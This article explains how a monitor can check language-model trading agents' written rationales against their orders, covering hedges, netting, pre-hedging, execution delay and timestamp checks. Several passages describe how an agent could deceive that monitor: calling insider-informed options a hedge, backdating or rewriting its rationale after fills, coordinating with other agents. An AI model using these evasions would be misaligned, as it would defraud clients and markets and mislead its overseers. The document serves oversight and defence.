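A firm can lawfully buy when the rationale favors selling, or sell when it favors buying, because it is offsetting a risk, restoring a target weight or combining several decisions into one order. Some of these orders have no rationale of their own, since software calculates them from positions the firm already holds. A monitor needs records of other instruments, and often of other agents, to judge these orders.

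### A delta hedge

Suppose an agent writes that options on Alder Foods are too cheap because the market underestimates how much the share price will move. It has no view on the direction. It buys 100 call contracts, each giving it the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price. Calls gain value when the share price rises, so the purchase alone would also be a bet on a rise.

The size of that unwanted bet depends on delta, the amount an option's value changes when the share price changes by \$1. At a delta of 0.5, the calls gain or lose about as much as 5,000 shares would (100 × 100 × 0.5) when the price changes slightly. The agent sells 5,000 borrowed shares (a short sale), so the two exposures cancel.

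A call's delta rises with the share price, so the agent has to keep adjusting the hedge:

| Event | Order in the shares | Share position | Calls, in equivalent shares | Net exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the calls with the share at \$50 | None | 0 | +5,000 | +5,000 |
| Agent hedges | Sell 5,000 | −5,000 | +5,000 | 0 |
| Price rises to \$52 and delta to 0.6 | None | −5,000 | +6,000 | +1,000 |
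| Agent adjusts | Sell 1,000 | −6,000 | +6,000 | 0 |
| Price returns to \$50 and delta to 0.5 | None | −6,000 | +5,000 | −1,000 |
| Agent adjusts | Buy 1,000 | −5,000 | +5,000 | 0 |

To a monitor that tracks only the stock, the agent looks like a short seller who loses \$10,000 as the price rises and responds by selling more. If the extractor recorded the call purchase as "buy Alder Foods", both sales will also appear to contradict the rationale. Across the whole book, each share order returns the net exposure to zero, and the calls gain about \$11,000 during the same rise.

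The agent also makes \$2,000 by selling 1,000 shares at \$52 and buying them back at \$50. The strategy profits from volatility when these gains exceed the value the options lose as they approach expiry. A profit on orders that seem to contradict the rationale is therefore not a sign of deception here.

Delta also changes with time and with the market's estimate of volatility, so a hedge order can occur even when the share price has not moved. Delta comes from a pricing model, and a monitor that uses a different model may calculate 0.57 instead of 0.6, which would imply a total hedge of 5,700 shares. The monitor should store the delta that the hedging software used and check separately whether it was reasonable.

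When separate software places the hedges, it should tag each order with the ID of the position being hedged and the version of the hedging policy in force. Otherwise the monitor will flag every hedge as an order with no recorded decision.

Checking the whole book can also expose abuse that checking the stock alone would miss. Suppose the agent holds the calls unhedged until just before they expire, then buys 500 shares in a burst that lifts the price above the strike price. The purchase is small and would match a rationale that praised the company. But it adds to an already positive exposure, and the calls gain far more than the shares cost. Haque (2026), in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, reports that trading desks are being urged to watch for abuse across instruments and venues.

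### Index hedges, pairs and rebalancing

An agent may expect a company to do better than the market without predicting what the market will do. Suppose it buys 5,000 shares of Alder Foods for \$250,000, and the share price tends to move 1.2% when the market index moves 1% (a beta of 1.2). To remove the effect of the market, the agent sells index futures worth \$300,000. If the index falls 10%, the shares should lose about \$30,000 and the futures should gain the same amount. The sale looks bearish, although the agent has expressed no view on the index. If Alder Foods is part of the index, the agent is also selling a little of the company it just bought.

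In a pairs trade, the agent buys shares in one company and sells shares in a similar one, to profit if the first outperforms the second. It might buy \$250,000 of Alder Foods and sell \$250,000 of a fictional rival, Cedar Foods, while writing that both are sound businesses and Alder is the cheaper one. An extractor that reads each company separately will find a favourable opinion of Cedar next to an order to sell it. The record of the rationale should list both legs, with their sides and the ratio between them. The monitor can then detect when only one leg trades, for example because a risk limit blocked the other, which leaves the account with a bet on price direction that the agent never intended.

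An agent can rebalance without changing its opinion of a stock. Suppose an account worth \$1,000,000 has a 30% target for Alder Foods and holds 6,000 shares at \$50. If the price rises to \$60 and nothing else changes, the account is worth \$1,060,000 and 30% comes to 5,300 shares. The agent therefore sells 700 shares, even though its view of the company is still favorable. The order is consistent with the target weight, but a monitor that compares it with the tone of the text will raise an alert.

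### Netting and internal crossing

An order can also run against an agent's view because it combines that agent's decision with someone else's. As Beason and Wahal describe, some investment firms match one portfolio's purchase of a security with another's sale on the same day and send only the remainder to a broker. This internal crossing saves brokerage costs and avoids moving the price. US funds that do it must meet strict conditions under Rule 17a-7.

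Suppose agent A decides to buy 3,000 shares of Alder Foods for one portfolio, and agent B decides to sell 5,000 for another.

| | Agent A | Agent B | What the market sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Buy 3,000 | Sell 5,000 | Nothing |
| Internal cross | Buys 3,000 | Sells 3,000 | No order from either agent |
| Remainder | None | Sells 2,000 | A sale of 2,000 |

A monitor that uses only the broker's records will report that A never traded and that B sold 3,000 shares too few. If it links the external order to both decisions, it will report that A asked to buy and the firm sold. The allocation records resolve all of these alerts.

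Netting within a single account is harder to trace. If A and B manage parts of the same account, the firm can reduce the sale from 5,000 shares to 2,000. No shares change hands between the agents, so the only evidence that A obtained its position is an entry in the firm's books, which an outside auditor cannot reconstruct from market data. Even Beason and Wahal's detailed records begin with the parent order that reached the broker and omit how the fills were later divided among funds.

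With the internal records, the monitor can check that the signed decisions add up to the external order, here 3,000 − 5,000 = −2,000. It can also check that purchases and sales within the cross are equal, and that each agent's crossed and external quantities add up to its decision, apart from any recorded shortfall.

The monitor should also compare the crossing price with the market price at the time, because a wrong price transfers money from one portfolio to the other. When several portfolios share external fills, it should check that the firm set the allocation rule before the trades. A firm that divides fills after seeing where the price went can give the best ones to a favoured account, even though every agent's side and size will still match.

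Firms can net hedges in the same way. Suppose another agent in the same book has sold 40 of the calls, which exposes the book to 2,000 shares in the opposite direction. Separately, the first agent would need to sell 5,000 shares and the second to buy 2,000, so the desk sells 3,000. That order hedges the whole book exactly, but it is the wrong size for either agent's options alone.

### When two agents trade with each other

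If a firm doesn't match opposing orders internally, they can meet on an exchange. Suppose A's execution algorithm has an order to buy 800 shares waiting at \$50.00, B's algorithm sells 800 at the best available price, and the exchange matches them. Both agents did what they said they would do, so comparing each rationale with its own orders reveals no problem. But if both accounts belong to the firm, the trade adds 800 shares to the market's recorded volume without changing what the firm owns.

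The result looks the same as wash trading, but US rules separate the two by intent. FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations* defines a self-trade as an unintentional match between orders from the same firm that leaves the beneficial owner unchanged. The beneficial owner is the person or firm that gains or loses from the holding. If A and B had been investing for different clients, beneficial ownership would have changed and the trade would have fallen outside the definition.

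Self-trades are generally legitimate under the rule, but FINRA's member firms must have procedures to look for and prevent patterns of them from a single algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones. FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they are in the same unit, defined as the smallest one with its own effective internal controls, unless the firm can show otherwise. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) gives examples of what a firm could show, such as effective information barriers, different managers or supervisors, or another form of independence. FINRA set no number of self-trades that is always acceptable, but it is more concerned when they make up a material share of trading in a security, because other investors may mistake the volume for real interest.

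Trades between separate agents can still look suspicious. In a notice on the proposed rule, which the SEC published in 2013, FINRA warned that frequent trades between unrelated algorithms may raise a presumption that someone intended the orders to trade with each other.

These rules predate language-model agents, but their test of relatedness can also apply to such agents. Two agents under the same supervisors would probably count as related, whatever their strategies. It would be difficult to show that agents in separate units are independent if they share a memory file or can message each other. A firm that wants to rely on separation should log what each agent could read.

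Opposing agents can also produce a pattern that resembles spoofing. FINRA prohibits a type of disruptive trading in which a party places several visible orders on one side of the market, supply and demand change, the party trades on the other side, and it then cancels the visible orders. If A's algorithm posts buy orders at several prices, B sells, and A's algorithm then cancels because the price has moved, the firm's combined record contains all four steps. The prohibition applies only when the pattern is frequent, but it covers people acting together. A monitor should therefore check the firm's combined orders for this pattern, then use the agents' separate decisions and the trigger for each cancellation to find out whether they were coordinating.

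Many trading venues offer to cancel one of two orders from the same firm if they would otherwise trade with each other. This prevents the self-trade but creates a cancellation that no price change explains. Without the venue's reason code, the monitor may treat that cancellation as evidence that the agent intended to cancel the order.

### Testing a claimed hedge

An agent can easily call an order that contradicts its view a "hedge", so the monitor should test the claim with figures. ESMA, the European Union's securities markets regulator, takes this approach in an answer on position reporting by non-financial companies. A position counts as hedging if it objectively reduces risks from the company's commercial activity. An exemption from position limits does not settle whether a position is a hedge. The answer concerns reporting, not market abuse, but the same principle suits a monitor because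 it depends on the exposure rather than on what the agent calls the order.

**Did the order reduce a measurable exposure?** If $E_0$ is the exposure before the order and $E_1$ the exposure after it, the share removed is

$$R = 1 - \frac{|E_1|}{|E_0|}$$

For the 100 calls at a delta of 0.5, the exposure starts at +5,000 shares.

| Shares sold | Exposure afterwards | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | +2,500 | 50% |
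| 5,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 7,500 | −2,500 | 50% |
| 12,000 | −7,000 | −40% |

**Was the ratio right?** Selling 2,500 shares gets the same score as selling 7,500, but the smaller sale only reduces the agent's bet on a rise, while the larger one turns it into a bet on a fall. The monitor should therefore check the sign of the remaining exposure as well as its size, and treat the 2,500 excess shares as a separate trade that needs its own reason.

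**Did the hedge start and end with the exposure?** If only 60 of the 100 contracts have filled, the agent needs to sell 3,000 shares, and selling 5,000 leaves it net short 2,000 shares. This may be an honest error by software that assumed a complete fill. If the agent later sells its calls but keeps the short position, that position stops reducing risk and becomes a bearish bet without a rationale.

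A monitor can check whether a policy written beforehand called for the order. For example, a policy might require the agent to adjust its hedge whenever net exposure passes 500 shares. The rise to \$52 creates an exposure of 1,000 shares, so the monitor can calculate that the agent should sell 1,000 shares at that point. The policy should name the exposures it covers, the permitted instruments, the target ratio and the event that triggers an adjustment.

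This last test is the most useful for exposing insider dealing. Suppose an agent holds 6,000 shares of Alder Foods, receives a tip that earnings will disappoint, and buys options that gain value if the price falls. It calls the options a hedge, and they do reduce a real exposure. The agent can also buy exactly the right number for its holding, so the trade passes the other tests. But if the policy required no hedge that day, the monitor has a reason to investigate what changed.

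If a policy lets the agent hedge at its own discretion, the monitor has almost nothing to check. Even under a strict policy, an agent with inside information could choose to trade only when the rules happen to require the trade, so a reviewer should still look at what the agent had read.

### Trading ahead of a client's order

These tests assume the exposure already exists, but in pre-hedging, a dealer trades to offset a risk it expects to take on from a client.

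Suppose a client asks a dealer's agent for a price at which to buy 100,000 shares of Alder Foods. If the client accepts, the dealer must deliver shares that it may not own. Before quoting, the agent buys 40,000 shares at an average of \$50.02, and the price rises to \$50.10. The dealer is now \$3,200 ahead on those shares. It can pass that gain to the client through a better quote, or keep it and charge the client the higher market price that its purchases helped create.

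The agent may describe exactly what it is doing, so its rationale and orders can match in every field. The dispute is over whether the stated purpose is acceptable.

#### Risk management or front-running

Defenders describe pre-hedging as ordinary risk management. GFMA (2025), a trade association for large financial firms, gives the example of a client who wants an interest-rate derivative that is large for its market. Before quoting, the dealer has to judge whether it can find enough buyers or sellers to manage the resulting position. FIA EPTA (2025), which represents European firms that trade with their own money, supports pre-hedging when there is a genuine risk-management reason. It considers a legitimate expectation that the client will trade fundamental to showing such a reason.

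Opponents say the dealer is front-running by using a client's confidential intentions to trade against that client. FESE (2022), the European exchanges' association, warned of market abuse, leaked information and unfair competition between brokers.

The disagreement over pre-hedging is sharpest when a client asks several dealers to compete. If five dealers each buy 20,000 shares in advance, they buy 100,000 shares before the client has bought any. The four that lose the trade then have to sell a combined 80,000 shares. Supporters reply that pre-hedging increases competition by letting smaller dealers quote for trades they could not otherwise risk.

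ESMA (2023) collected 32 responses on the subject and found that the two sides disagreed widely. Critics also argued that the client carries the risk the dealer claims to be managing, because the dealer can keep the gain if the price moves in its favor and worsen or withdraw its quote if the price moves against it. One critic called this "free optionality".

The evidence on whether pre-hedging helps or harms clients is too thin to support the strongest general claims on either side. ESMA cited a 2020 study by Henderson, Pearson and Wang, which concluded that dealers who hedge derivatives in advance tend to influence prices in their own favour when they have an incentive to do so. But the study concerned structured products sold to retail investors, and no respondent commented on it. Almost no respondent gave a concrete example of pre-hedging that clearly harmed a client.

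#### The ESMA and IOSCO texts

In its July 2023 report, ESMA said it had found no arguments for a ban on pre-hedging "at this stage". It concluded that only a dealer trading on its own account can legitimately pre-hedge, because an agent that passes the whole trade to its client has no risk to reduce. Pre-hedging is also illegitimate if the dealer has no expectation of winning the trade. A client's consent creates at most a presumption of legitimacy, which other evidence can overturn. ESMA also treats the instrument's liquidity as an indicator of whether pre-hedging is legitimate, although most respondents objected that dealers need to manage risk in liquid markets too.

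The International Organization of Securities Commissions, IOSCO (2025), whose members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, published its final report on 3 November 2025. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, trading counts as pre-hedging under IOSCO's definition only if it meets four conditions:

- The dealer trades as principal, on its own account.
- It trades in the same or a related instrument, after learning of an expected client trade and before the client has agreed terms or irrevocably accepted a quote.
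- It trades to manage the risk of that expected trade.
- It intends to benefit the client.

IOSCO also recommends that dealers limit their effect on the market, disclose the practice and keep adequate records. They should consider how to close the position if the client trades with someone else, since closing it can disturb the market too.

Another law firm, CMS, compared the final text with the 2024 consultation. The final text makes the intention to benefit the client an explicit part of the definition but weakens the recommendation on consent. Dealers should now "seek to receive" consent at the start of the relationship, whereas the earlier draft recommended that they obtain it. FX Markets' *Will Iosco's guidance solve pre-hedging puzzle?* reports that investment firms doubted the consent provision would end their concerns.

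IOSCO leaves each regulator to decide whether to adopt the text. In the United States, Pham (2025) wrote in *Statement By Acting CFTC Chairman Caroline D. Pham On IOSCO Pre-Hedging Report* that the report reflects the CFTC's position and that no further rules should be necessary. The UK's FCA plans to review its rules in response, according to CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*. CMS noted in November 2025 that it was unclear whether ESMA would resume its work on the subject.

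Court decisions have not drawn a clear line either. Hemstedt (2025), in *IOSCO Publishes Report on Pre-Hedging*, describes the case of Mark Johnson, a former head of trading at HSBC convicted in 2017. A court overturned his conviction in 2025, largely because the rules on managing the risk of large trades were uncertain.

#### What a monitor can record

Regulators have left pre-hedging to case-by-case judgement, so a monitor cannot settle these cases and should send them to a reviewer with the facts needed to judge them. Most of ESMA's respondents said that dealers could not provide evidence for each trade of their expectations, their risk-management needs and the client's benefit. A minority thought that existing records would be enough. The minority's view is easier to defend if an agent writes its reasons before trading, because it can record its estimated chance of winning the trade and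 the size of the risk it expects.

The reviewer can then compare those estimates with outcomes. If an agent pre-hedges 200 requests, claims an even chance of winning each one and wins ten, its stated expectation was unreasonable. The log should also show when the client's request arrived, what the dealer bought before quoting, how the price moved, who kept any gain, and how the dealer disposed of any shares it did not need.

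## Price moves between decision and execution

An order can match its rationale in instrument, side and size and still trade at a price the agent never considered. The market keeps moving while the model runs and the orders wait, so a monitor needs the duration of each stage to judge the price.

### Where the time goes

The newest price in an agent's prompt may be seconds or minutes old. More time passes while the model reasons and the order goes through risk checks and approvals, and the execution algorithm may then spread the fills over an hour. An agent that runs on a schedule also can't react until its next turn.

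An agent's reasoning alone can take minutes. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source framework in which several language-model agents discuss each trade. The median decision over five complete runs took more than 240 seconds, even with the smallest supported model and the shortest reasoning. Conventional trading algorithms typically respond in less than a tenth of a second.

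A single call to a small model is much quicker. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 0.39 to 1.3 seconds per trading decision for models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. In their simulation of one day's trading in Nvidia and Amazon, the 7-billion-parameter versions responded faster but lost money, while the 14-billion-parameter versions made a profit.

Other parts of the system also add delays. In *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026), one search of an agent's memory took about 3.1 seconds with text-based matching and 0.006 seconds with a method that compared market indicators.

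The amount of reasoning also varies widely between models. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had models score 25 shares at a time. Averaged over all the reasoning settings tested, DeepSeek-Flash produced about 16,600 reasoning tokens (short units of text) per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna about 46. Latency also depends on the provider and how it delivers the response, so a firm should time its own agent and repeat the measurement after changing a model or setting.

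An agent's schedule often adds more delay than its model does. On DX Terminal Pro, each agent had a turn every four to five minutes. DXAP's agents ran every 15 minutes, 30 minutes, hour or four hours, and could set triggers to wake sooner. If an event happens at a random moment between turns, the average wait is half the interval, which is about two and a half minutes on the fastest schedule and two hours on the slowest.

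Barton and colleagues describe a wave of 438 sales of one token on DX Terminal Pro, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. At that pace, about 30 sales would take place between an agent's consecutive turns.

Many published results leave these delays out. Yao and Zheng warn that a strategy may look strong if a backtest trades at the closing price that produced the signal, but weaker if the order has to wait for the next available price. In their live test, Yu and colleagues found that delaying agents' actions consistently hurt performance.

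### How delay makes an honest rationale look false

Suppose an agent decides to buy 5,000 shares of Alder Foods, and the morning goes as follows.

| Time | Event | Midpoint of the best quotes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Newest price in the agent's prompt | \$50.00 |
| 10:04 | Agent finishes its rationale | \$50.06 |
| 10:05 | First child order | \$50.10 |
| 10:35 | Execution window ends | \$50.40 |

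The agent writes that the shares are cheap at \$50.00 because they are worth \$50.20, but the account pays an average of \$50.24. A monitor that compares the word "cheap" with the fills will report a contradiction, although the statement was consistent with the price the agent had read. The monitor should compare the statement with the price in the prompt, and separately check why the order kept buying above \$50.20.

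A limit order can fail for the same reason. An order with a limit of \$50.02 would probably have traded at the 10:00 price, but by 10:05 the price has moved away from the limit, and the order sits unfilled until it expires. Checking the limit against the 10:00 quotes, rather than later ones, shows that the agent chose a realistic price.

A conditional order can stay active after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the agent places a stop order to sell at \$47 in case Thursday's results disappoint. The results are good, but nobody cancels the order, and a general fall in the market triggers it a week later. The sale follows the agent's instruction even though the stated reason no longer applies. An expiry date on each condition would prevent this.

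The condition itself may also change, as when a trailing stop moves automatically as the price moves in the trader's favour. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), which covers mostly simulated trades, the recorded stop differed from the opening one on 40% of trades because a trailing stop had moved. A monitor therefore needs the history of each stop, not just its original level. If the agent promises to sell below \$48 but places no standing order, the monitor also has to allow for the agent's schedule, because an agent with a turn every four hours could keep that promise almost four hours late.

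News during the delay creates the most serious confusion. Suppose a rival announces a takeover bid for Alder Foods at 10:20, when the algorithm has bought half the shares. Purchases minutes before a takeover announcement are a classic sign of insider dealing. According to the log, the agent decided to buy at 10:04, and the execution schedule placed the purchases close to the news. That explains the timing but does not clear the agent. An insider would also have decided before the news was public, so the reviewer still has to check what the agent had read.

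Delay can also hide insider dealing. If the agent reads a tip at 9:50 and its orders fill after the news becomes public at 10:20, the purchases look like an ordinary reaction to the news. A monitor should therefore compare the time of the news with the times of both the decision and the fills.

### Implementation shortfall

Traders already measure the cost of these delays using implementation shortfall, which is the cost of carrying out an investment decision. Sagade and colleagues credit Perold (1988) with the definition. The measure compares the actual result with that of an imaginary account that traded the whole quantity instantly at the decision price. Perold divided it into execution costs and the opportunity cost of trades that never happened. A monitor can usefully separate the cost of delay from the cost of execution, because different systems cause them.

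For a purchase of $Q$ shares of which $F$ fill, the shortfall before fees is

$$F(P_1 - P_0) + F(\bar{P} - P_1) + (Q - F)(P_2 - P_0)$$

Here $P_0$ is the decision price, $P_1$ the midpoint when execution starts, $\bar{P}$ the average price paid, and $P_2$ the midpoint at the end. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 Alder Foods shares fill at an average of \$50.24.

| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
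| Delay | 4,000 × (\$50.10 − \$50.06) | \$160 |
| Execution | 4,000 × (\$50.24 − \$50.10) | \$560 |
| Missed trades | 1,000 × (\$50.40 − \$50.06) | \$340 |
| Total | | \$1,060 |

The total is about 0.42% of the intended purchase. It would have been negative, a gain, if the price had fallen far enough.

This calculation starts from the price when the agent finished deciding, but the agent based its decision on an earlier price of \$50.00. Starting from \$50.00 raises the total to \$1,360, so the four minutes of reasoning cost \$300. The monitor should store both the last price the agent read, to check whether its statements were true, and the decision price, to measure how well the rest of the system carried out the decision.

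Sagade and colleagues had to start their calculations at the midpoint just before the first child order traded. They also could not measure missed trades, because reconstructed orders do not show the planned size. A firm that keeps its agents' rationales has both the price at the time of the decision and the planned size.

### A tolerance band for price

To decide whether delay could explain a price difference, the monitor needs an estimate of how far prices normally move between decision and execution. A buyer who accepts the sellers' price pays half the spread above the midpoint, and the order's own impact may push the price higher. The midpoint also moves for reasons unrelated to the order.

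If price changes in successive minutes are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their variances add up. The variance over $t$ minutes is $t\sigma^2$, so the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{t}$. The tolerance band is then

$$\text{band} = \frac{s}{2} + I + k\sigma\sqrt{t}$$

where $s$ is the spread, $I$ is the expected impact, and $k$ is the number of standard deviations the monitor accepts. The choice of $k$ depends on how many alerts reviewers can examine.

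Suppose Alder Foods has an annual volatility of 40%. A year of 252 trading days, each 390 minutes long, has 98,280 trading minutes, so $\sigma$ is 40% divided by the square root of 98,280, or about 0.128% per minute. The table assumes a half-spread of 0.02%, an expected impact of 0.05% and $k = 2$.

| Delay | One standard deviation | Tolerance band | Band at \$50 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.29% | 0.64% | \$0.32 |
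| 15 minutes | 0.49% | 1.06% | \$0.53 |
| 30 minutes | 0.70% | 1.47% | \$0.73 |
| 4 hours | 1.98% | 4.02% | \$2.01 |

Multiplying the delay by six multiplies the standard deviation by only about 2.4. The spread and impact always worsen the trader's price, but the midpoint can move either way, so the monitor should also accept purchases up to $k\sigma\sqrt{t}$ below the starting price. A buy order that waits at the best bid can save another half-spread.

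The band applies to a price the agent mentioned or acted on, not to a limit it set. If the agent writes that it will pay no more than \$50.50, a fill at \$50.51 breaks that limit, no matter how volatile the share is.

For a sliced order, using the time of the last fill as $t$ makes the band too wide, because the early fills had less time to drift. If the algorithm trades evenly for $T$ minutes after an initial delay of $d$ minutes, the standard deviation of the average market price over the window is

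$$\sigma\sqrt{d + \frac{T}{3}}$$

In the example, $d$, measured from the last price the agent read, is 5 minutes and $T$ is 30 minutes, so the effective delay is 15 minutes and the band is 1.06%. The average fill of \$50.24 was 0.48% above \$50.00, well inside the band. Using the full 35 minutes would have widened the band to 1.58%.

#### Estimating impact and volatility

Firms should estimate the expected price impact from their own fills. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) uses the TradeArena simulator, which makes impact proportional to the order's share of trading volume. At the default stress-test setting, an order for 1% of the volume would move the price against the trader by 0.15%. Brokers also affect execution costs. Sagade and colleagues found that customers' orders cost about 0.05% more to execute than similar orders that brokers traded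 for themselves, possibly because brokers monitored the customers' orders less actively.

A monitor needs a recent volatility estimate for the specific instrument. Barton and colleagues report an hourly standard deviation of 0.31% for the calmest sixth of DXAP's positions and 1.75% for the most volatile sixth, or about 0.15% and 0.88% over 15 minutes. If price changes were normally distributed, a monitor that allowed every trade a 0.5% price difference would flag about 0.1% of honest trades in the calm markets and 57% in the volatile ones.

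A difference too small to trigger an alert on one trade may still be significant over many. Across 100 independent trades with five-minute delays, random price moves change the average difference by only about 0.03%. If an agent's purchases cost on average 0.2% more than spread and impact can explain, something is wrong, even if every purchase falls within the band. As with unfilled orders, the trades need to come from many different days.

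### Jumps and fat tails

Prices can jump, but the square-root rule assumes many small, independent changes. Wang and Saxena recount how a fake press release in 2000 wiped \$2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. For a share with 40% annual volatility, one standard deviation over 16 minutes is about 0.5%, so even a 5% fall would be a ten-standard-deviation event under the rule. In the 2010 flash crash, the market fell about 9% and recovered within the hour.

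Large price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies. For one of the simulated markets in the same paper, Xue drew price shocks from a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of fat tails, and added jumps. The next table compares that distribution, without jumps, with a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

| Standard deviations allowed ($k$) | Outside the band, normal | Outside the band, fat-tailed |
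|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.62% |

With a band of two standard deviations, the normal and fat-tailed models predict nearly the same rate of false alerts. At four, the normal model predicts one false alert in about 16,000 trades and the fat-tailed model one in about 160. A firm that widens its band to reduce false alerts will therefore eliminate fewer of them than the normal model predicts. It should set the band from the price changes it has observed over delays of the same length.

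Price changes may not be independent either. On DX Terminal Pro, agents reacted to the same rising prices and volumes, and at one point made 441 purchases of a single token in a minute. Each purchase made the next more likely, so prices could move much further than the square-root rule predicts. The rule also fails when an agent decides after the close and its order trades at the next open, because a full night's news arrives in almost no trading time.

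When the monitor has a complete price history, it can avoid much of this problem by comparing each fill with the midpoint at the moment of the fill. Suppose an agent decides to buy at \$50.00, the price jumps, and the order fills at \$54.02 when the midpoint is \$54.00. The fill is far outside any reasonable band, but the market move accounts for all but two cents of the difference. If an order instead fills at \$50.50 after 15 minutes, when the midpoint is still \$50.00, that price would be within the band. But the account paid 1% more than the market price for no visible reason, perhaps to benefit whoever was selling.

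This comparison is weaker if the agent's own orders moved the midpoint, which can easily happen in a thinly traded token. In that case, the reviewer should check how much of the trading during the delay came from the agent and related accounts.

### Timing luck

Small differences in timing can also make identical agents look different. Barton and colleagues ran identical DXAP setups on schedules offset by 15 minutes and compared the profits and losses:

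| Pair | One schedule | Offset schedule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −\$88 | +\$21 | \$109 |
| B | +\$17 | −\$38 | \$55 |
| C | +\$9 | −\$75 | \$84 |

Most of the effects the laboratory wanted to measure were smaller than these differences. Ordinary price moves over a few trades could account for much of the gap. The typical DXAP position was worth about \$5,000, and in moderately volatile markets, one standard deviation of price movement over 15 minutes was roughly 0.4%, or \$20 per entry. The two agents also read different prices, so they may have chosen different trades.

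A reviewer should be careful when comparing an agent with its peers. If two agents have the same instructions and one buys just before a rise, its better result is weak evidence of inside information. Running copies of an agent on staggered schedules would show how much results vary with timing alone. Two copies may also write opposite rationales a few minutes apart without either being dishonest.

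Rankings of agents can also depend on how orders fill. Xue compared 12 trading policies on identical simulated price paths, first with immediate fills and then with a delay of one time step and other realistic frictions. In a volatile market with two assets, the two rankings by risk-adjusted return had a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 means the same order. In a calm market the correlation was 0.82, although the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped. Rankings by total return changed less, with a correlation of 0.70 in the volatile market. A firm that investigates agents with unusually good risk-adjusted returns may partly be selecting for how their orders happened to fill.

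### Clocks and timestamps

All these checks depend on knowing which event happened first, but the timestamps come from several clocks. Suppose the clock on the server that stores rationales is two seconds ahead of the exchange's. An agent finishes its rationale at 10:04:00, and its order fills one second later. The log will date the rationale 10:04:02 and the fill 10:04:01, so the agent will appear to have invented its reason after trading.

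The firm should synchronise its clocks to a common reference, record times in a single time zone, and regularly measure the remaining error. If one clock may be wrong by 0.5 seconds and another by 0.1, the monitor cannot determine the order of two events recorded less than 0.6 seconds apart, and should mark it as undetermined. Sequence numbers can often resolve these cases, because they show which message the software handled first even when the clocks disagree.

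Price timestamps can mislead in a similar way. A five-minute price record labelled 10:00 may cover the five minutes before or after that time. If the monitor assumes the wrong interval, it may conclude that the agent had a price before it existed. Barton and colleagues found an apparent trading advantage based on a time lag, but retracted it after tracing it to a timestamp error.

Even with perfect clocks, the firm has to lock the rationale and its timestamp before the first fill to rule out hindsight. An agent that writes its reason at 10:35 can describe a purchase as a response to takeover news from 10:20, even though it began buying at 10:05. It can also choose a target price that makes the fills look successful.

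To prevent this, the order software can hold the first child order until a separate log has stored the rationale, added its own timestamp and returned a receipt. The time should come from that log because a language model can write any time in its text. If the agent changes its decision during execution, the log should add the new rationale with its own timestamp so the monitor can tell which child orders the new rationale covers.

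## Measuring the baseline mismatch rate

Once a monitor can explain slices, shortfalls, clips, hedges and price moves, a firm can count how many non-abusive decisions still show a mismatch. The raw mismatch rate is the share of non-abusive decisions that show a mismatch before the monitor applies any explanation. The residual rate is the share that still show one afterwards. The raw rate indicates how many mismatches the explanations need to account for, and the residual rate determines how many false alerts reach reviewers.

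### The matching rule sets the rate

Both rates depend on the matching rule as well as on the agent. For example, a rule that compares child orders with the stated size will give a far higher rate than one that compares parent orders.

The table uses data from Liu and colleagues' simulated Chinese accounts. It gives the share of trading points at which the model's report, its trade requests or the system's responses disagreed with the account or could not be verified.

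| Model | Report | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 25.0% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 11.3% | 17.0% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek V3.2 on reports but worse on requests, so even the ranking of the models depends on the rule.

The mismatch rate also depends on which decisions are counted. Qwen3 235B's requests failed the check at 22.5% of the points where it traded, but at only 5.3% of all its decision points, because it usually did not trade. A firm should report decisions to trade separately from decisions to hold, but check both, since an order that follows a decision to hold is also a mismatch.

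The firm should settle on its matching rule before counting mismatches. Barton and colleagues warn that when a researcher tries 35 nested definitions, one of them can look significant by chance. A firm that tries many matching rules and keeps the one with the lowest mismatch rate makes the same mistake.

### What published studies have measured

No published study appears to have directly measured the raw or residual mismatch rate for language-model trading agents. Few have the data to, since Ren and colleagues found only a handful of studies that link orders to intent.

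The report check by Liu and colleagues comes closest to measuring the baseline, with mismatch rates from zero to 25% depending on the model. But the models wrote those reports after trading, the simulator left out most of the causes of mismatches in real orders, and the study did not separate benign causes from others.

Tian and colleagues tested a narrower kind of statement. Their agents could commit to a minimum share of cash or a maximum position size, and after execution a program checked whether the account met that commitment. In the cryptocurrency experiment, the agents kept 94.4% of 3,065 commitments, but this average was raised by the roughly 97% of valid decisions that contained no orders. When agents proposed orders, they kept only 176 of 281 commitments (62.6%).

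Most of the failures on those active decisions have a recorded cause. The risk gate rejected 87 proposals outright, and these rejections account for 94 of the 105 broken commitments. Among the proposals that passed the gate, the agents broke 11 of 150 commitments, so excluding the rejections lowers the failure rate from 37% to 7%. These rates cover only two numerical promises in the rationale.

Other published figures each cover a single stage of a trade. Xue reports fill rates and clips, and the simulator in *ReguSim* rejected between 8.9% and 18.9% of orders, depending on the model. Neither kind of figure can be used as a mismatch rate, because an order can fill completely and still contradict its rationale, and a rejected child order may not change the parent order's total if the algorithm sends another.

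### Counting what each cause explains

A firm can measure both rates from its own records in five steps:

1. Choose a matching rule and a period that includes quiet and busy days.
2. Apply the rule to every decision to get the raw count.
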